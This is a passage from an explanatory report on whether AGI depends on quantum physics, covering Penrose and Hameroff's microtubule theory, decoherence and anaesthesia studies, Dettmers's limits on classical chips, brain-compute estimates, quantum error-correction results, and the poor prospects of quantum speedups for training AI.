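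Quantum computers differ from classical ones only in efficiency. Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness* credits this result to David Deutsch's 1985 paper, *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, which Penrose presented to the Royal Society. Procedure A in the Gödel argument could therefore run on a quantum computer, and all four steps would still work.

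Penrose also applies the argument to an imaginary machine that can always find out whether an ordinary program will stop. Such a machine still cannot answer some questions about machines like itself, so he concludes that the physics behind understanding must involve something that even this machine could not compute.

The confusion is understandable because Hameroff and Penrose say that microtubules perform quantum computations, but in their theory the uncomputable step occurs when gravity ends the computation. An engineered quantum computer would be no more able than a laptop to do anything uncomputable, since its measurements give random results. Someone who accepts Penrose's argument should therefore expect AGI only from a new kind of machine, based on physics that nobody has worked out. Progress with qubits is not evidence of when that might happen.

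### How long quantum states could last in a brain

Quantum states are hard to maintain in a warm, wet brain, and Tegmark calculated how quickly decoherence would destroy them. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its outer membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have a million ions on both sides of the membrane at once. One collision with another ion or a water molecule is enough to reveal where an ion is. A single ion would stay in both places for about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million ions, the first collision comes about a million times sooner, after roughly 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

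Tegmark estimated that quantum states in microtubules would decohere in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain processes he compared this with take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer. A better-shielded quantum system elsewhere in the brain would not help the argument much, because it would decohere as soon as it communicated with the neurons.

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński accept Tegmark's result for whole neurons, but the microtubule theory doesn't need whole neurons to be in superposition. They argue that he tested the wrong model of microtubules. He assumed that electric charges were in two places at least 24 nanometres apart, whereas in the theory the atomic nuclei in each tubulin shift by only about their own width, some ten million times less. Hagan and colleagues also treated tubulin's charges as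 largely cancelling out and allowed for the way water weakens electric forces.

| Calculation | Time before decoherence |
|---|---|
| Tegmark, neuron firing | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ seconds |
| Tegmark, microtubules | 10⁻¹³ seconds |
| Hagan and colleagues, corrected model | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds |
| Hagan and colleagues, with shielding | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds |

They also make a fair point about Tegmark's formula. It predicts that quantum states become shorter-lived as the temperature falls towards absolute zero, when in practice they last longer.

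Only the shielded figure is long enough, and it depends on a gel of the protein actin forming around bundles of microtubules and keeping the surrounding water ordered. Hagan and colleagues give reasons why this could happen but report no measurement of a quantum state lasting that long.

The number of tubulins is a further problem. Hagan and colleagues estimate that a billion of them acting together would take half a second to collapse under gravity. At forty collapses a second, each can take only 25 milliseconds, which would require about 20 billion tubulins. But the decoherence estimate uses the electrical properties of a single tubulin, and larger quantum states usually decohere faster. The corrected times therefore probably greatly overestimate how long a state of the size the theory needs would last.

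The sceptical review *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) sides with Tegmark and finds quantum computation in the brain very implausible. Hameroff and Penrose have since changed their theory and now favour the idea that the information is stored in the spin of electrons, a magnetic property, so neither set of calculations fits the current version exactly. They also cite evidence that plants use quantum effects in photosynthesis at ordinary temperatures. This shows that warmth doesn't rule out every quantum effect in living things, but capturing light is a much smaller task than linking billions of proteins across many neurons.

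### What the anaesthesia experiments measured

Recent experiments have mostly tested this idea with anaesthetics, which switch off consciousness while leaving much of the brain working. If consciousness depends on quantum states in microtubules, anaesthetics should disturb those states.

In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave eight rats a drug that binds to microtubules and stabilises them. They timed how long the anaesthetic gas isoflurane took to work, counting a rat as unconscious when it no longer turned over after being put on its back. After receiving the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose consciousness, and seven of the eight showed a delay. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

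But the sessions with the drug always came after those without it, and rats may become more tolerant of isoflurane with practice. Khan and colleagues cautiously estimated that tolerance could account for 40 of the 69 seconds. Four rats that never had the drug also slowed by 69 seconds over a longer series of sessions. When the team left out eight unusual results, the likely range for the delay was 13 to 43 seconds, which tolerance alone might explain.

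Later work makes it more likely that the effect is real. *Conscious active inference II*, from the same laboratory, reports that a study in mice confirmed the link between microtubule drugs and isoflurane. The critical review *Quantum theories of consciousness* describes a broad replication with other drugs that act on microtubules.

None of these animal experiments measured a quantum state, so even a solid result of this kind would show only that microtubules matter for anaesthesia. Changing microtubules could affect the brain in ordinary, non-quantum ways, because they carry supplies to the connections between neurons.

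Some of the building blocks of tubulin absorb ultraviolet light and pass the energy to their neighbours. In one laboratory experiment, researchers measured how far this energy travelled through microtubules in a solution. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* gives the average distance as 6.6 nanometres, falling to 5.8 with the anaesthetic isoflurane and 5.6 with another, etomidate.

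So anaesthetics affect how energy moves through microtubules, by 12% to 15%. But the energy travels only 6.6 nanometres, less than the length of one tubulin (about 8 nanometres). The experiment also did not test whether a living brain uses this energy to think.

Supporters of the theory point out that decades of research on other proteins haven't produced a single explanation of how anaesthetics work, an argument set out in *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*. A good test would compare many anaesthetics at several doses to see whether the strongest ones also weaken quantum signals in microtubules the most. *Quantum theories of consciousness* says that the only match of this kind so far comes from a computer model of how anaesthetics reduce the light that tubulin gives off. If real microtubules behaved the same way, the theory would have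 much better support, although its claims about gravity and uncomputable choices would still need separate evidence.

### What AI's proofs mean for Penrose's argument

The brain contains quantum effects, because all chemistry depends on quantum mechanics. But nobody has shown that the brain computes with them. Even if it does, intelligence may not require them, because a machine might get the same results in another way.

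The mathematics that AI produced in 2026 is strong evidence that intelligence does not need quantum effects. Penrose chose mathematics as his main example of what computers can't do, and his argument in *Shadows* was meant to show that ordinary AI methods could not produce a robot that understands mathematics. In 1996 he also did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could manage "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue", and he expected careful questioning to expose a machine without real understanding. AI on classical chips now converses fluently and has proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. That hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that a certain program never stops, which is the kind of statement Penrose's argument is about.

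A defender of Penrose could say that AI's understanding comes from the human mathematicians whose work it trained on. Penrose made a similar point in 1996 about a computer that looks up stored answers, which someone with understanding has to supply. But nobody could have stored a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture before one existed. Training is also a computation, so a computer can evidently absorb whatever AI gained from human proofs and use it on new problems.

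No list of successes can refute the logical argument. When a computer checks a proof, it confirms that each step follows the rules of a fixed formal system, and Penrose never denied that machines could work inside such systems. He says that people can see beyond any of them. But mathematicians can write almost all their proofs in the same systems, so an ability to see beyond them seems to matter very little in research. It would matter most in deciding which new axioms to trust, but Aaronson's example suggests that people are often unsure about that too.

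Even without uncomputable physics, microtubules could still delay AGI if they did a great deal of ordinary computing. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that the tubulins in one neuron could carry out 10¹⁶ operations a second, as many as the usual estimate for the whole brain. With 10¹¹ neurons, the brain would then be 100 billion times more powerful than usually estimated, and a machine that matched it would be far out of reach. However, AI has reached research-level mathematics with far less computing power, so at least that part of intelligence doesn't require so much. It is less certain whether physical skills and learning from few examples do, since people still have an advantage in both.

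Proofs by AI systems do not show how human brains work or settle the question of consciousness. Penrose believes that understanding requires awareness. He could say that the systems prove theorems without understanding them, but then understanding is less necessary for mathematics than he thought. If he granted that they understand the theorems, he would have to give up either the claim that understanding requires awareness or the claim that a computer can't be aware.

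Aaronson agrees with Penrose that consciousness is mysterious but doubts that uncomputable powers would explain it. A machine that could tell whether any program will stop seems to him just as robotic as an ordinary computer. The question of consciousness makes little difference to forecasts of AGI, because all the definitions that forecasters use concern what a system can do. A machine could meet them whether or not it is conscious.

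## Whether ordinary chips will run out of power, and when quantum machines will be ready

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist, also thinks that ordinary computers can never match a human mind, but for a much more practical reason than Penrose's. He believes that intelligence depends on computing power, and that physical limits will stop ordinary chips far short of the brain. His argument doesn't rely on quantum effects, because as far as he knows, the brain does not use quantum computing, at least not in a way that helps it much.

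### Why Dettmers thinks chips will fall short

Dettmers set out this view in late August 2020 in an online discussion, *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines*. He was then a doctoral student working on very large language models and making them run faster on GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. He is now a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

Even in 2020, Dettmers's phrase "physically impossible" applied only to AGI in a strict sense, a system that responds as a competent person would and makes no "silly" mistakes. For a system that only has to solve problems better than people on average, and may sometimes be stupid, he roughly agreed with Ethan Perez, another researcher in the discussion. Perez gave a 25% chance that existing methods would produce AGI between 2024 and 2037, and spread most of the remaining probability evenly over the century.

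He listed several limits on classical chips:

- Engineers can't build parts smaller than atoms, and the smaller the parts they print, the more defects they get.
- Each square centimetre of chip can get rid of only so much heat.
- The fast memory on a chip becomes slower as it gets larger.
- Signals can't travel faster than light, and large clusters lose time moving data around. Dettmers noted that doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubled the training time.

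He thought chips could realistically improve about a hundredfold, and that networks designed to spread over more chips might add another factor of 10 to 100. Even with both gains, he expected computers to remain hopelessly far behind the brain. His earlier essay, *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* (Dettmers, 2015), estimated the brain's computing power and concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. According to a critical reply, *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, his estimate was at least 10²¹ operations a second.

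Quantum computers were the only solution he could see. He expected their power to grow "double exponentially", a pattern known as Neven's law. If the number of qubits doubles every year, the number of amplitudes grows far faster, from 65,536 with 16 qubits to about 4 billion with 32 and 18 billion billion with 64. Whether this would help AI depended on how fast the overhead of correcting errors grew. If it grew exponentially, quantum computers would be useful for chemistry but not for AI. If it grew more slowly, they would overtake classical computers in 2035 and be vastly more powerful by 2037.

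He therefore thought AGI would arrive around 2035 to 2037 or never. He had doubts even about those dates, because nobody knew what quantum AI algorithms would look like or how to feed data to a quantum computer fast enough.

Dettmers's later and better-known essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), doesn't mention quantum computers. He argues mainly from the difficulty of moving data. A chip can easily do arithmetic faster than its memory can supply the numbers, and memory now takes up almost all of the chip's area. He thinks GPUs stopped getting better value around 2018, and that later gains came from one-off changes, such as using less precise numbers. In December 2025 he expected only one or two more years of progress from scaling. He had also made his definition of AGI stricter by adding physical work, for which training data are very expensive to collect.

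Dettmers does consider AI useful. A month later he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and that an AI model had written over 95% of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictation.

### How much computing a brain does

Dettmers's argument depends on the brain being far more powerful than any computer people could build. The most careful investigation of the brain's computing power is Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

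Carlsmith's main method is to count the signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, and each carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second in total. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it must perform 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought this range would also cover learning, though he was less sure about that.

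Another method takes a part of the brain that computers can already imitate and scales it up. The answers vary widely depending on which model of the retina is used.

| Estimate or machine | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Brain, from an early model of the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Brain, from signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Brain, from neural-network models of the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
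| Brain, Dettmers in 2015 | At least 10²¹ |
| One Nvidia H100 chip | 10¹⁵ |
| 100,000 H100 chips | 10²⁰ |

The H100 was one of the best AI chips in 2023, and the largest training clusters now have more than 100,000 chips at least as good. A single H100 matches Carlsmith's central estimate. Matching Dettmers's figure would take a million H100s, which would draw about 700 megawatts. That is a lot of power for one artificial brain, but companies are already investing in sites that use a gigawatt.

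These comparisons overstate the chips' performance because they use the chips' top speed at arithmetic. Carlsmith left out memory and the speed of moving data, which Dettmers now thinks matter most. Dan Fu, who works on GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied to Dettmers that developers vastly underuse current chips and could gain another factor of ten through better design, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025). The company sells computing, so it has an interest in making this claim. But if Fu is right, some of the shortfall in performance is an engineering problem rather than a physical limit.

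The speed of light alone doesn't make a brain-like machine impossible. Another participant in the 2020 discussion pointed out that a neuron takes about five milliseconds to pass on a signal, and light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time, so a computer the size of the moon could keep pace with a brain. This argument doesn't apply to today's training methods, which need chips to exchange results much more often.

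None of these figures includes the computing needed to create the software. Carlsmith stresses that training a system takes far more computing than running it, so a chip that could run a human-level mind might arrive decades before anyone could train such a mind. Total training compute therefore matters more for AGI dates than the speed of one chip.

### How much better ordinary chips can get

Dettmers's hundredfold estimate for chips has held up well. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated how little energy a conventional chip could use per operation. They added up the energy needed to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, and found that leaking current hardly mattered. Their central estimate for the limit is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. This is uncertain by a factor of five either way, so the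 limit could easily be 40 or 1,000 times.

At the recent pace, with efficiency doubling every 2.7 years, a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years, so improvement would run out around 2044. Progress could well slow before then.

A brain runs on about 20 watts. With that much power, the H100's technology can do about 3 × 10¹³ operations a second, and a chip at the estimated limit could do about 6 × 10¹⁵, which is more than Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. But if the brain does 10²¹ operations a second, it is more than 100,000 times as efficient as that chip. Dettmers and his critics can therefore agree about chips and still disagree about AGI, because their estimates of the brain differ by a factor of a million.

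Efficiency also matters less for a computer than for an animal. Ho and colleagues used an electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, an H100 costs 7 cents an hour to power, and a machine that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would cost $2 an hour. That's well below most people's wages, although the chips would cost much more than the electricity.

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the paper, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, so he evidently doesn't think such a limit rules out AGI.

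The limit also applies only to today's kind of chip. Ho and colleagues excluded designs that recover the energy they use, calculate inside the memory, or send signals as light, all of which are classical. Calculating inside the memory would directly address the problem that worries Dettmers most. These designs may prove impractical, but if conventional chips stop improving, engineers can try them before they need qubits.

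### What slower chips would do to the date

Better chips account for only a small part of AI's growth. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that the computing used for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade. Computing power per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year, and spending about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third, or perhaps less, each year.

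The fourfold growth can't last for long. If spending rose 2.5-fold every year for ten years, the cost of a training cluster would rise from $1 billion to $9.5 trillion. Electricity would run short sooner. Each year computing grows fourfold while chips become only 1.3 times as energy-efficient, so power use roughly triples. A cluster that needs 100 megawatts today would need about 28 gigawatts in five years, the output of about 28 large nuclear reactors. Genewein and colleagues think the trends might continue until at least the end of the decade, but they also think today's approach might reach its limits by then.

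Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. (Nobody knows the real figure.) This is how long it would take if different parts of the growth stopped:

| What keeps improving | Growth per year | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, chips and algorithms | 11-fold | 3 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 4.5-fold | 5 years |
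| Algorithms only | 3-fold | 6 years |
| Algorithms only, at half the pace | 1.7-fold | 13 years |

If chips stopped improving tomorrow, the date for AGI would move later, but progress would continue. On the slowest path, a forty-year wait would mean that AGI needs about 3.5 billion times today's effective compute. The slowdown could be worse than the table suggests, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. It could also be milder, because companies can train for longer or build more of the same chips.

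None of this makes a quantum computer necessary. AGI would need one only if it required a calculation that classical computers couldn't do, no matter how many chips people build or how good their algorithms become. The limits on chips that Dettmers describes don't identify such a calculation.

His forecast that scaling would soon run out has also fared poorly in its first year. In late 2025 he thought AI progress might be reaching a plateau, but in 2026 AI solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics and OpenAI's pretraining began to improve much faster. He allowed for one or two more years, so the forecast could still come true at the end of 2027. He also still has a case under his strict definition, since the best models make mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't, but it isn't obvious that more computing power would fix them.

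### How extra qubits remove errors

The quantum half of Dettmers's argument depended on the cost of error correction, and there the news since 2020 has been very good.

Ordinary computers can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, the vote is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. A quantum computer can't do this, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied and measuring it destroys it. A quantum code instead spreads the state of one logical qubit across many physical qubits. Measuring extra qubits shows whether groups of these physical qubits are still consistent, without revealing the logical qubit's state.

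The extra qubits and checks can also go wrong. If the physical error rate is above a certain threshold, a bigger code adds errors faster than it removes them. Below the threshold, the bigger code wins. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, give the usual formula for the logical error rate:

logical error rate ∝ (p ÷ p_th)^((d + 1)/2)

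Here p is the physical error rate, p_th is the threshold, and d is the code's distance, which measures how many errors it can withstand. A code of distance 7, for example, can correct any three errors at once. Each increase of 2 in the distance multiplies the logical error rate by p ÷ p_th. If the physical error rate is a tenth of the threshold, each such increase cuts the logical error rate by 90%.

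Lavasani and colleagues at Quantinuum tested three sizes of code on the company's Helios machine, which uses charged barium atoms as qubits. The last row of the table is a projection from their results.

| Distance | Qubits holding the state | Total with checking qubits | Errors per million rounds of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 550 |
| 5 | 19 | 37 | 38 |
| 7 | 37 | 73 | 5 |
| 19 (projected) | 271 | 541 | 0.000002 |

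Errors fell about twelvefold with each step. If that continued, going from distance 7 to distance 19 would cut errors about three-million-fold but take only seven times as many qubits. The number of qubits needed would therefore grow far more slowly than exponentially, which was Dettmers's condition for quantum computers to matter to AI. In 2020 he had thought the data showed the opposite.

The projection assumes that a much larger machine would be as accurate as Helios, which nobody has shown. The figure for distance 7 also comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be three or nine per million.

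Storing a qubit is also easier than calculating with it. Lavasani and colleagues found about 70 errors per million operations when they ran operations on pairs of logical qubits at distance 5. They did not test the "T gates" that a general quantum computer needs, and without such gates a classical computer can efficiently simulate the calculation. They also worked out the corrections after the experiment. A working machine has to do this while it runs, and their fastest methods look quick enough.

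### Quantum hardware in late 2026

Helios has 98 qubits, enough for only one logical qubit at distance 7. Its error rate is still far lower than the previous best from another company, Google's 105-qubit Willow chip, which had about 772 errors per million rounds in comparable tests, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*.

Other codes fit in more logical qubits but protect them less. In September 2026, *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* reported a code on Helios that stores two logical qubits in 20 physical ones. Enlarging the block from 10 physical qubits to 20 cut errors 4.5-fold.

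In July, IBM (2026) announced that it and the University of Chicago had run a much larger calculation, using 70 logical qubits for 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, with logical error rates a tenth of the physical ones. The calculation took about 15 minutes, and IBM considers it out of practical reach for classical computers. But the team chose it because it is hard for classical computers to simulate, not because the answer was needed.

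The year before, a Harvard-led team had combined the main elements of an error-corrected quantum computer in a system of 448 atoms. Lead author Dolev Bluvstein called the design "conceptually scalable" but said many technical challenges remained before a machine with millions of qubits could be built, according to Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025).

Useful work probably needs about 100 very reliable logical qubits. At five errors per million rounds, 100 logical qubits would suffer an error roughly every 2,000 rounds. At the projected rate for distance 19, they could run for billions of rounds before an error. Quantinuum thinks about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with one error in a trillion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026). That is close to the table's figure for holding the states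 alone. Adding a separate set of checking qubits would bring the total to about 54,000. Both totals are hundreds of times the size of Helios.

Quantinuum (2026) expects its first universal error-corrected computer, Apollo, to be available by 2029. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who wasn't involved in the Helios study, thought a scaled-up version could do useful work with fewer than a million physical qubits. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech was more cautious, because it isn't yet known whether errors will stay so low in more complex operations.

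Earlier roadmaps are a reason for caution too. In early 2024 the company QuEra planned a machine with 10 logical qubits for late that year and one with 10,000 physical qubits for 2026, according to Live Science's *World's 1st fault-tolerant quantum computer launching this year* (2024). The Harvard team works with QuEra, and its 448-atom system of November 2025 was less than a twentieth the size of the planned 10,000-qubit machine. The number of logical qubits in leading experiments has also grown slowly, from 48 in December 2023 to 70 in July 2026. Accuracy has improved much faster than size, and a company can be on schedule for one but years behind on the other.

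Speed is a further problem for Dettmers's forecast. Lavasani and colleagues trained neural networks to identify errors, and at distance 7 these need about 0.35 to 0.5 milliseconds per round, roughly a tenth of the time Helios takes to produce one. Helios therefore completes only a few hundred rounds a second, while an H100 does 10¹⁵ operations. Other kinds of qubit are faster, but any quantum computer must save a huge number of steps to beat a classical one. More qubits give it vastly more amplitudes, as Neven's law implies, but these help only with problems that have a suitable structure. Even if the hardware works, training an AI may not be one of them.

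### If AGI did need a quantum computer

If Dettmers was right in 2020 that AGI needs quantum hardware, Apollo's target date would make 2029 about the earliest AGI could arrive, and only if a first-generation machine were enough. Dettmers's own window of 2035 to 2037 is still possible.

A later date depends on assumptions about how large the machine must be and how fast the hardware grows. The table below starts from Helios's 98 qubits in October 2026 and assumes 541 physical qubits per logical qubit.

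| Logical qubits needed | Physical qubits | Date if numbers double every year | Date if they double every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54,000 | 2036 | 2045 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 million | 2043 | 2058 |
| 1 million | 541 million | 2049 | 2072 |

Only the bottom right figure falls between 2066 and 2076, so hardware alone gives the old forty-to-fifty-year estimate only if the machine needed is enormous and growth is slow. Nobody has shown that AGI would need a million logical qubits, or any other number. Better error-correcting codes would make all these dates earlier, while unexpected errors in large machines would make them later.

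Researchers would also have to learn how to use the machine. Rodney Brooks usually allows 10 to 20 years for a new idea to reach a solid demonstration. If working quantum methods for AI took that long after the hardware arrived, a machine ready in 2045 would lead to AGI between 2055 and 2065, and one ready in 2058 would lead to it between 2068 and 2078. So a believer in quantum AGI can reach the old estimate without a million logical qubits, but only by assuming a long wait for these methods after the long wait for hardware.

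In 2020, Dettmers expected quantum computers to deliver AGI by about 2037 or not at all. He never forecast a wait of forty to fifty years, and his view left no chance of AGI arriving between 2066 and 2076.

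## Whether a quantum computer would make AI learn faster

Even if AGI doesn't need quantum hardware, a quantum computer could bring it closer if it trained AI much faster than ordinary chips. Ordinary AI chips already do thousands of calculations at once, and a quantum computer's ability to hold every possible answer helps only if interference can single out the right one. Popular accounts often take the speedup for granted. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* says quantum computing could give an AI system "considerably more processing capacity than the best models today", on the mistaken grounds that quantum computers calculate in parallel while classical ones must work in sequence.

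Hartmut Neven, who founded and leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, makes a better case. Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, write that AI with access to quantum hardware will have "capabilities inaccessible to AI running solely on classical hardware". They predict that AI will have turned into "Quantum AI" by its hundredth birthday, which would be 2056 if AI began with the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name. (Maria Spiropulu, a physicist at Caltech, co-founded a quantum networking company, so both have a stake in the prediction.)

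Quantum computers could probably do some calculations that are impractical on classical computers. By one estimate, a quantum computer could factor a 2,048-bit number in hours, while a classical supercomputer would need trillions of years. But factoring large numbers is very different from learning to write, plan or do a job. A quantum computer would speed up that kind of learning only if some quantum algorithm were better at training AI than classical methods.

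### A square-root gain on a slow machine

Grover's algorithm searches a list that has no useful order. If one of N combinations opens a lock, an ordinary computer may have to try nearly all of them, but Grover's algorithm needs only about √N steps, or roughly a thousand for a million combinations. It starts with equal amplitudes for all the combinations, and each step moves a little more amplitude to the right one. An AI developer could in principle use it to search for the best training settings or the best move in a game.

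The difficulty is that each quantum step takes so long. Suppose a quantum computer does 10⁴ logical steps a second, an ordinary chip does 10¹⁴, and either machine can test one possibility in one step. They finish together when

N ÷ 10¹⁴ = √N ÷ 10⁴, so √N = 10¹⁰ and N = 10²⁰.

Both machines then take 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. On any shorter list the ordinary chip wins. If testing each possibility takes 1,000 steps, break-even comes after about 32 years. The result depends heavily on the two speeds:

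| Quantum steps per second | Classical steps per second | Possibilities at break-even | Time with 1 step per test | Time with 1,000 steps per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10²⁰ | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ | 100 seconds | 28 hours |
| 10⁴ | 10¹⁹ | 10³⁰ | 3,200 years | 3.2 million years |
| 10⁶ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁶ | 4 months | 320 years |

A hundredfold faster quantum computer cuts the time ten-thousandfold, so better hardware could make a great difference. But the bottom two rows, which assume 100,000 chips instead of one, are closer to how companies train AI. Adding quantum computers helps less than adding chips. If 100 quantum computers share a list, each still takes √(N ÷ 100) steps, so the search goes only ten times faster.

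Hoefler, Häner and Troyer did this calculation in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023) for a hypothetical quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits and logical operations that take 10 microseconds. It could multiply about 10,500 pairs of 16-bit numbers a second, compared with 550 trillion for a single classical chip purpose-built with the technology of Nvidia's A100. For a square-root gain to let the quantum computer overtake the chip within two weeks, each test could use at most 68 simple logical operations, which is less than one multiplication requires. A cube-root gain would allow 45,800 multiplications per test, and a fourth-root gain 2.8 million. The paper concluded that quantum computers need more than a square-root gain to be practical, even though its comparison ignored many of the quantum computer's overheads and included only one classical chip.

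A newer and even less favourable estimate, from *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025), puts the overall quantum slowdown at a factor of 10¹³. Slower operations account for a factor of 1,000, error correction for another 100, and the number of parallel calculations a GPU can do for the same money for the remaining 100 million. With that slowdown, Grover's algorithm breaks even at 10²⁶ possibilities. The largest search for training settings that Gundlach and colleagues knew of had involved several hundred experiments. Each experiment also requires training a model, which takes far more than 1,000 steps, and the results vary randomly from run to run, which can make Grover's algorithm fail.

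Some estimates for other problems are much more favorable to quantum computers. *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (2025) finds that a machine with about 74 million physical qubits could beat the best classical solvers at a logic puzzle within a few hours. But for another family of algorithms, *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (2026) puts the break-even runtime at about 1,000 years, even under optimistic hardware assumptions. Neither estimate is about training AI.

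Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers, called matrices. For two tables with N rows and N columns, the usual method takes about N³ steps, and a quantum method could take about N² if approximate answers were good enough. In one of Meta's largest open models, N is about 16,000, so the quantum method would need about 16,000 times fewer steps. If each of those steps were 10¹³ times slower, the quantum method would still take about 600 million times as long as the usual one.

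### The linear-equations algorithm and its fine print

Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd found a quantum algorithm with a far bigger potential gain. It solves sets of linear equations, which many learning methods use. For N equations in N unknowns, a classical computer needs at least about N steps, but the quantum algorithm's steps grow only with the logarithm of N. It stores the unknowns as amplitudes, so 40 qubits are enough for a trillion of them.

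In 2015 Scott Aaronson pointed out how much this gain depends on conditions that the headline leaves out:

- The computer must be able to load the known numbers into amplitudes quickly. Loading a trillion numbers one at a time takes a trillion steps.
- It must have quick access to the coefficients of the equations, which in practice usually means that nearly all of them are zero.
- The equations must be well conditioned, so that a small error in the input doesn't cause a huge error in the answer. The original algorithm's running time grows with the square of the condition number, which measures this sensitivity. If the number is a million, the algorithm takes a trillion times as long as it would if the number were 1.
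- The user must want only a summary of the answer. Measurement destroys the quantum state, so reading out all trillion unknowns would take at least a trillion runs.

In 2024, Junyu Liu and colleagues proposed training neural networks with this algorithm. Ordinary training changes a network's parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the network's errors. The equations for these steps are not linear, because they multiply parameters together. Liu's team treats each product as a new unknown, which turns a series of training steps into one enormous set of linear equations.

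In *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026) estimated when quantum-enhanced training would become faster than classical training. They assumed, in the quantum computer's favour, that only 100 parameters matter in the result, however large the network is.

| What the comparison includes | Parameters at break-even | Time at break-even |
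|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations | 1,000 | 10⁹ seconds (32 years) |
| Loading the input and reading out the answer as well | 1 million | 10¹⁹ seconds (320 billion years) |
| The whole process, against ordinary training | 10²¹ | Over 10²⁰ seconds (3 trillion years) |

The network in the last row is over a billion times larger than DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. If a tenth of the parameters matter, rather than just 100 of them, the quantum method never catches up once the comparison includes reading them out.

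These figures are very rough. Wolf and colleagues used an older, slower version of the algorithm because it was the only one with a published hardware estimate. They also assumed that neither machine works in parallel and that the ordinary computer performs only a billion operations a second, about a millionth of what a single H100 chip can do.

Even an infinitely fast quantum computer would make training only about 100 times faster in this set-up, because an ordinary computer must first work out how the network's errors change with every parameter. Ordinary training does this at each of the 100 steps in the comparison, while the quantum method does it once for all 100.

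### Getting the data in

Large language models learn from about ten trillion pieces of text, or 160 trillion bits at two bytes each. The future quantum computer that Hoefler and colleagues imagined takes in a billion bits a second, so it would need about 44 hours to read the text once, compared with 16 seconds for a classical chip. A quantum computer also loses its state when measured, so it usually has to load the data again for each run. A thousand runs would take five years. For this reason, Hoefler and colleagues expect quantum computers to be good at "big compute" problems on small data.

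Quantum random access memory (QRAM) would avoid the problem by letting a quantum computer look up many stored items in superposition. Spiropulu and Neven describe a method for using it to train certain networks. They estimate that, for *n* training examples and *t* rounds, ordinary training takes about *t* × *n*² steps, while the quantum method takes about *n* + *t* × log *n*. For a trillion examples and ten rounds, that is 10²⁵ steps compared with 10¹².

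This would be a very large gain, and this proposal is the closest to what AI companies do. But nobody has built a large QRAM. Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that how to make one reliable at a reasonable cost is an open question, and Gundlach and colleagues think this could be as hard as building the quantum computer itself, or impossible.

The method also applies only to very wide networks that behave almost like a simpler kind of model. Its inventors checked that a standard collection of handwritten digits meets the method's conditions, but Gundlach and colleagues doubt that data in general would. As far as they know, the method gives a trained network's answers but not its parameters. If so, a company couldn't train a model this way and then run it on ordinary chips.

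### Training signals that vanish

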